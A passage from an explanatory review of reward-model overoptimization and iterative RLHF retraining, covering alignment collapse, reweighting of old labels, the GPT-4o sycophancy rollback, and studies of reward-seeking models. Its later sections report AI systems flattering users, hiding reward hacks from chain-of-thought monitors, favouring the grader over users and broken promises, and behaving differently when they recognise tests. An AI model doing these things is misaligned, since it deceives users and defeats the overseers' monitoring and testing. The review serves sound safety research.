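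Pooling the data from different rounds worked better than combining the reward models from those rounds. Averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point mattered as much as the data. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had also become less varied, which limited what later training could learn from. Policies that restarted from the reference policy, with labels sampled in the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters.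 These policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

For most methods, gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four under every design. Retraining can also take several rounds to have a visible effect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) pooled the data and restarted the policy each round. Training still amplified an unwanted bias in the first three rounds, amplified it more slowly in the fourth, and largely stopped amplifying it in the fifth, though response quality fell somewhat.

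### The policy as leader

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, analyses the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader, because its responses become the training data. The reward model, with parameters φ, is the follower, and retraining sets φ to the best fit to those data, φ*(θ). If J is the policy's penalized proxy reward, the leader's objective is J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

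∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the steering term, is the effect of the policy's responses on the next reward model, multiplied by the effect of that change on the policy's reward. PPO and similar algorithms omit the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors.

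One reason correct labels can reinforce an error is timing. By the time retraining lowers the score of an overrated response, the policy has already changed and can reach other overrated responses. Another reason is that the policy determines which responses receive labels. The paper proves this second effect for a case in which a response is a list of numbers y and the reward model is a weighted sum, w · y. With a penalty of β/2 times the squared length of y, the best response is y = w/β, which points in the same direction as w. The next training step adds a multiple of y to w, so retraining can change only the length of w and cannot correct a wrong initial direction.

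For example, suppose a response's true value is 10 · exp(−0.3 · d²), where d is its distance from the ideal response. Let β be 0.2, and suppose the initial direction comes closest to the ideal response three units from the origin, where it is 1 unit away. The response at that point is the best in that direction and is worth 7.4. With small training steps and no other penalty, the loop goes past it and settles about 4.4 units from the origin, at a response worth about 4. As in the earlier example with answers A and B, the reward model scores the policy's own response correctly even though a better one exists.

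Gauthier and colleagues restore the steering term with little computation by estimating how much one training step on a response would change that response's own score, r. If the reward model is trained on squared error against the true value U, the change is proportional to −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖², where ∇r is the gradient of r with respect to the reward model's parameters. Their method, foresighted policy optimization, multiplies this quantity by a constant γ and adds it to the proxy reward. This lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones.

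The exact steering term does not always have this effect, because the leader in the game maximizes the proxy reward after retraining, not the true reward. Suppose a reward model has a single parameter w and scores response A as w and response B as −w. The policy usually gives A, and the model overrates B. Training on B lowers B's score, which raises w and therefore A's score, so the exact term gives B a bonus. This example shows that the exact solution, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as self-correcting, can also favour responses that inflate future scores. The simplified correction avoids this problem because it includes only a response's effect on its own score.

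### Two small tests

In the first test of the correction, each response was a list of ten numbers, and the true value had a single narrow peak. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 steps, five new responses received their true values as labels, and the reward model trained on the latest 50. Under standard training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, it reached the peak, and five random seeds gave similar results.

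This correction used the true value of each response, which real developers don't have. If c stands for γ · ‖∇r‖², the corrected reward is

r − c · (r − U) = (1 − c) · r + c · U

For c between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the proxy reward and the true reward, so the policy's improvement is unsurprising. The test can't show how much of the improvement comes from anticipating the reward model's next update.

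In the language-model test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote eight short responses to each of 500 prompts, one prompt at a time, and trained on the highest-scoring response. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that response and a reference response. One version of the correction used true preferences for all eight candidates. The other worked without those preferences, estimating the reward model's error from how its scores had changed at its latest update. After training, a separate language model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

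With true preferences, the corrected policy beat the standard one in 63.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. Without true preferences, it won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers these figures to 61.3% and 52.5%. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for the second result, using a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the evidence is weak for the version that developers could use. Each policy also came from a single training run.

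The "true preferences" were also unusual because they came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which rated each response by how probable it found it. A correction based on these ratings pulls the policy back towards responses the original model would have written, much as a KL penalty does. The published comparisons are only between the three trained policies, so they don't show whether any of them improved on the original model.

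Like the retraining theorem, the theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during training in the ten-dimensional test, and it failed at every one. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one that included the loss's curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. In the language model test, they trained only the reward model's final scoring layer, so that test provides little evidence about reward models in which all parameters are trained.

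### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wolf and colleagues compare later rounds with the first, while Gauthier and colleagues compare the final policy with the best possible response. A loop can improve greatly on its first round and still settle far from the best response. The two loops also differed in nearly every part of their design.

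| | Wolf and colleagues, best setting | Gauthier and colleagues, ten-dimensional test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 |
| New labels per round | 1,000 comparisons | 5 true values |
| Labels kept | All | Latest 50 |
| Policy at the start of a round | Reference policy | Previous policy |
| Reward model at the start of a round | Same initial model | Previous reward model |

Gauthier and colleagues varied two of these design choices in the ten-dimensional test, without applying their correction. Enlarging the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping every past label with the original small network. Keeping the latest 500 labels instead of 50 did not reliably help, although 500 labels cover the previous 100 rounds.

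They conclude that collapse is likely when the reward model lacks the capacity to represent the true utility. Their results suggest a narrower explanation. The small network did well when trained on the full history, so its size alone can't have caused the failure. A small network trained only on recent responses probably fits them by making its scores for other responses less accurate, and the policy can then exploit those errors. A larger network can fit the recent responses with less damage to its other scores, and training on the full history penalizes that damage directly.

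This explanation fits the benefit that Wolf and colleagues found from pooling, but it doesn't explain why their loop also worked with only the latest labels. It may have worked because restarting from the reference policy removes the behaviours the policy learned from earlier reward-model errors, and the new reward model was trained on labelled examples of those errors. Without a restart, the policy has to unlearn those behaviours. Wolf and colleagues also saw the policy fail to recover when they let it continue, which is where their design and results are closest to the other study's.

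One experiment could test all of this by independently varying the reward model's size, the labels it keeps and the policy's starting point, with the same total number of labels in every condition. After each round, researchers would measure the reward model's accuracy on responses from the current policy and from earlier rounds. If forgetting causes the collapse, accuracy on the earlier responses should fall before the policy returns to similar ones, and keeping old labels should prevent both the drop and the return. If restarts prevent the collapse, a policy trained without them should fail even with a large reward model that keeps every label. A simpler first step would be to restart the policy every few hundred rounds in the ten-dimensional test while keeping only the latest 50 labels.

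### Reweighting the old labels

Labelling new responses in every round is expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. The method uses the same change of measure as the theoretical bounds.

Suppose the reference policy π₀ wrote the compared responses. The probability that a prompt x appears, that the policy writes responses a and b, and that the annotator prefers a is

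P(x) · π₀(a | x) · π₀(b | x) · P(a preferred to b | x)

For the current policy π, only the two middle factors change. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels the prompt and the human judgement, which leaves the weight

w = [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)]

If response a has become twice as likely under the current policy and response b three times as likely, their comparison gets a weight w of six. The average of w times the usual loss over the old comparisons equals the average loss over comparisons of the current policy's responses. With unlimited data, minimizing this weighted average gives the reward model that best fits comparisons of the current policy's responses, without any new labels.

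Large weights are a problem when data is limited. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the retrained model's excess loss that is proportional to W, the largest possible weight. If the model's ordinary bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, the developer needs W² times as many comparisons to keep the same bound with weighting. For example, if each response can become at most 10 times as likely, W is 100 and the developer needs 10,000 times as many.

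The language-model experiments therefore use much flatter weights. They first replace w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. No comparison has a weight above 1.003, and even one whose probability has fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ has a weight of about 0.9. The theorem applies to the original weights, so it does not cover this version.

The method still produced better policies. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored a policy's response above the dataset's reference response. Standard training used PPO for every model except the largest, which used GRPO.

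| Task and policy | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, with win rates of 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%. With the gold reward model, retraining the 1-billion-parameter summarizer more than three times brought little further gain.

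Much of the gain may come from changing the KL reference rather than from reweighting the reward model. Whenever Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they also measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the KL reference, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Weakening the original KL penalty alone did not match the full method. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would show whether the small differences in weight contribute anything.

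Ackermann and colleagues give clearer evidence for the weighting in a toy problem with two-dimensional responses, where they used the full weights. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the policy's true reward fell after an initial rise. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it could not fit every region at once, and fitting it mainly to the current region could improve it a lot.

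Reweighting the old comparisons requires the original policy's probability for each response, and it adds no new judgements. If the old comparisons contain no example of a new trick, reweighting them will not reveal it, but labelling the new policy's responses can.

### Reward models that read the policy's internal state

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a reward model that receives both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states (the numbers the policy's network computes while processing the response). After every policy update, the method trains R2M's final scoring layer and a small module that combines the two inputs. Each training pair consists of the responses that R2M itself scored highest and lowest for a prompt, so the method needs no new labels.

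In summarization, R2M raised the win rate of one training algorithm from 75.3% to 81.6%. On a chat benchmark, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 28.4% to 34.5%. The hidden states seem to matter, because retraining only the scoring layer on its own rankings lowered the summarization win rate to 66.9%.

R2M's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% for the original reward model to between 77% and 79%. That test doesn't measure accuracy on the optimized policy's responses. Errors on those responses are a particular risk because R2M chooses its training pairs using its own scores. If it scores a bad response highest, the next update treats that response as preferred and strengthens the error.

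## What developers of deployed systems have reported

Researchers who use a gold reward can see when a policy starts to exploit its reward model. Developers of deployed systems don't have a gold reward, and they publish little about their reward models. However, OpenAI and Google have described a few cases in which training changed what a reward or a test measured.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

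On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

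An invented example shows how this could happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 1.5 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agreeable answer's total reward is 0.5 lower. With equal weights, it is 0.25 higher. If both answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.1, the optimal policy favours the candid answer by 148 to 1 under the original weights and the agreeable one by 12 to 1 under equal weights. Checking each signal separately would give the same results before and after the weights changed, so a certificate for each signal does not cover their weighted sum.

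Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

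The A/B test probably missed the problem because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users upvote flattery, a more flattering model scores higher on both the reward and the test. A shift in the responses can't explain the miss, because the test measured the updated model's own answers to real users. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

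The choice of test prompts may also have mattered. OpenAI says that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Agreeing too readily can do more harm in those conversations than in a coding task, but OpenAI does not report how many of its test prompts asked for personal advice.

The evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence that the tests missed the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It did not publish a rate of sycophancy or a comparison with versions that lacked one of the changes. An otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal would have shown how much that signal contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

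By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

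The longer post mostly describes changes to testing. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It did not say whether it had kept the thumbs signal or changed its weight.

### A penalty that hid what it was meant to reduce

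Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning itself. The run was small and not part of any production model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

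A monitor that caught every mention would therefore have caught about 89% of the hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end. Anyone who measured hacking by how often these terms appeared would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

Google also examined a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less. The comparison covers only mentions, so it does not show that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking.

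### Tests that a policy can recognize

A test can mislead even if nobody trains against it, because a policy may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, which is any process that scores the model, such as a reward model, an automated test or a monitor. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

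To test whether a model is influenced more by its grader's preferences or its users', Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy then uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the grader's preference has more influence than the users'. The documents describe the preferences but not how AI models act on them, because the model might otherwise imitate the described behaviour.

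The method needs two opposing preferences. In early trials with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want that style too.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. But on the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

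They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any preference they read about. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

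The largest effect was on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards task completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of that preference. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

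This matters for any certificate based on testing the finished policy. Suppose a policy never gives harmful answers to prompts that look like tests, but does so for 5% of other prompts. If all 300 test prompts look like tests, all 300 answers will be harmless. By the earlier calculation, developers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful. That is correct for prompts that look like tests, but the rate in ordinary use is 5%. Testing more prompts of the same kind would lower the 1% bound without bringing it closer to the rate in ordinary use. Reweighting the results wouldn't help either, because ordinary prompts had no chance of appearing in the test.

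Tests for reward-seeking can have the same weakness. An o3 checkpoint that had to choose between its grader and users once reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues conveyed preferences through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt.

A model may notice a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In a report on Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic said that a monitor reading the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had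 been helping it earn reward.

The o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves and may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models had different training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

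### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if the reward never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If s is the level of a trait in a response and w is the density ratio between the policies after and before an update, the average trait level changes by

E₁[s] − E₀[s] = Cov₀(w, s)

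Training raises w for high-reward responses, so traits that accompany high reward become more common. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If training removes the bad answers and doubles the probability of every good one, the phrase goes from 50% of answers to 60%, even though the phrase itself is never rewarded. The paper tested the equation on a small policy whose trait levels could be calculated exactly. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and rarer if they correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched these changes.

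Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 100 of them, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000.

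An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could dominate after sufficiently varied training even when it was very rare at the start.

If the prediction holds for large models, it complicates a common remedy for proxy errors, training on a wider range of cases. More varied comparisons can make a reward model more accurate on new outputs, but giving the policy more varied tasks could strengthen its tendency to follow the grader, even where the grader is wrong. Developers can study the two effects separately by broadening the reward model's data without broadening the policy's tasks.

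### What technical reports disclose

Several recent models were trained with language models as judges, but their developers reveal little about how reliable those judges are. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reviewed the technical reports for three Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself to grade answers against rubrics. Kimi K2 also judges its own answers, using rubrics to compare them in pairs, while Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. None of the reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. The review comes from the company that developed the calibrated judge described earlier, so the company has an interest in pointing out this gap.

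How much the omission matters depends on how training uses the scores. A tournament uses only the winner of each comparison, so overconfidence does no harm if the judge picks the right winners. Calibration matters more when developers compare scores across prompts or add several signals together, as OpenAI does. When a policy judges its own outputs, updating the policy may also change the judge, so accuracy measured on an early version may not hold for a later one. The judge may also share the policy's mistakes.

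Developers also disclose little about how often they refresh their reward data. Votes from ChatGPT users provide fresh labels on a deployed model's answers, but OpenAI did not say how often it retrains its reward models or how accurate they are on the updated policy's answers. The GPT-4o case also suggests that fresh labels are not enough, because users' votes can favour flattery however recent they are. The retraining experiments did not face this problem because they defined the gold model's labels as correct.

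These accounts can't show how often reward models fail in practice, because developers choose which cases to publish. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but its detailed post explains the training of only the one it withdrew. A company has little reason to publish such an explanation for an update that worked well or whose faults nobody noticed. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need developers to report, for every release, how often the reward model agreed with independent human judgements of the final policy's answers.
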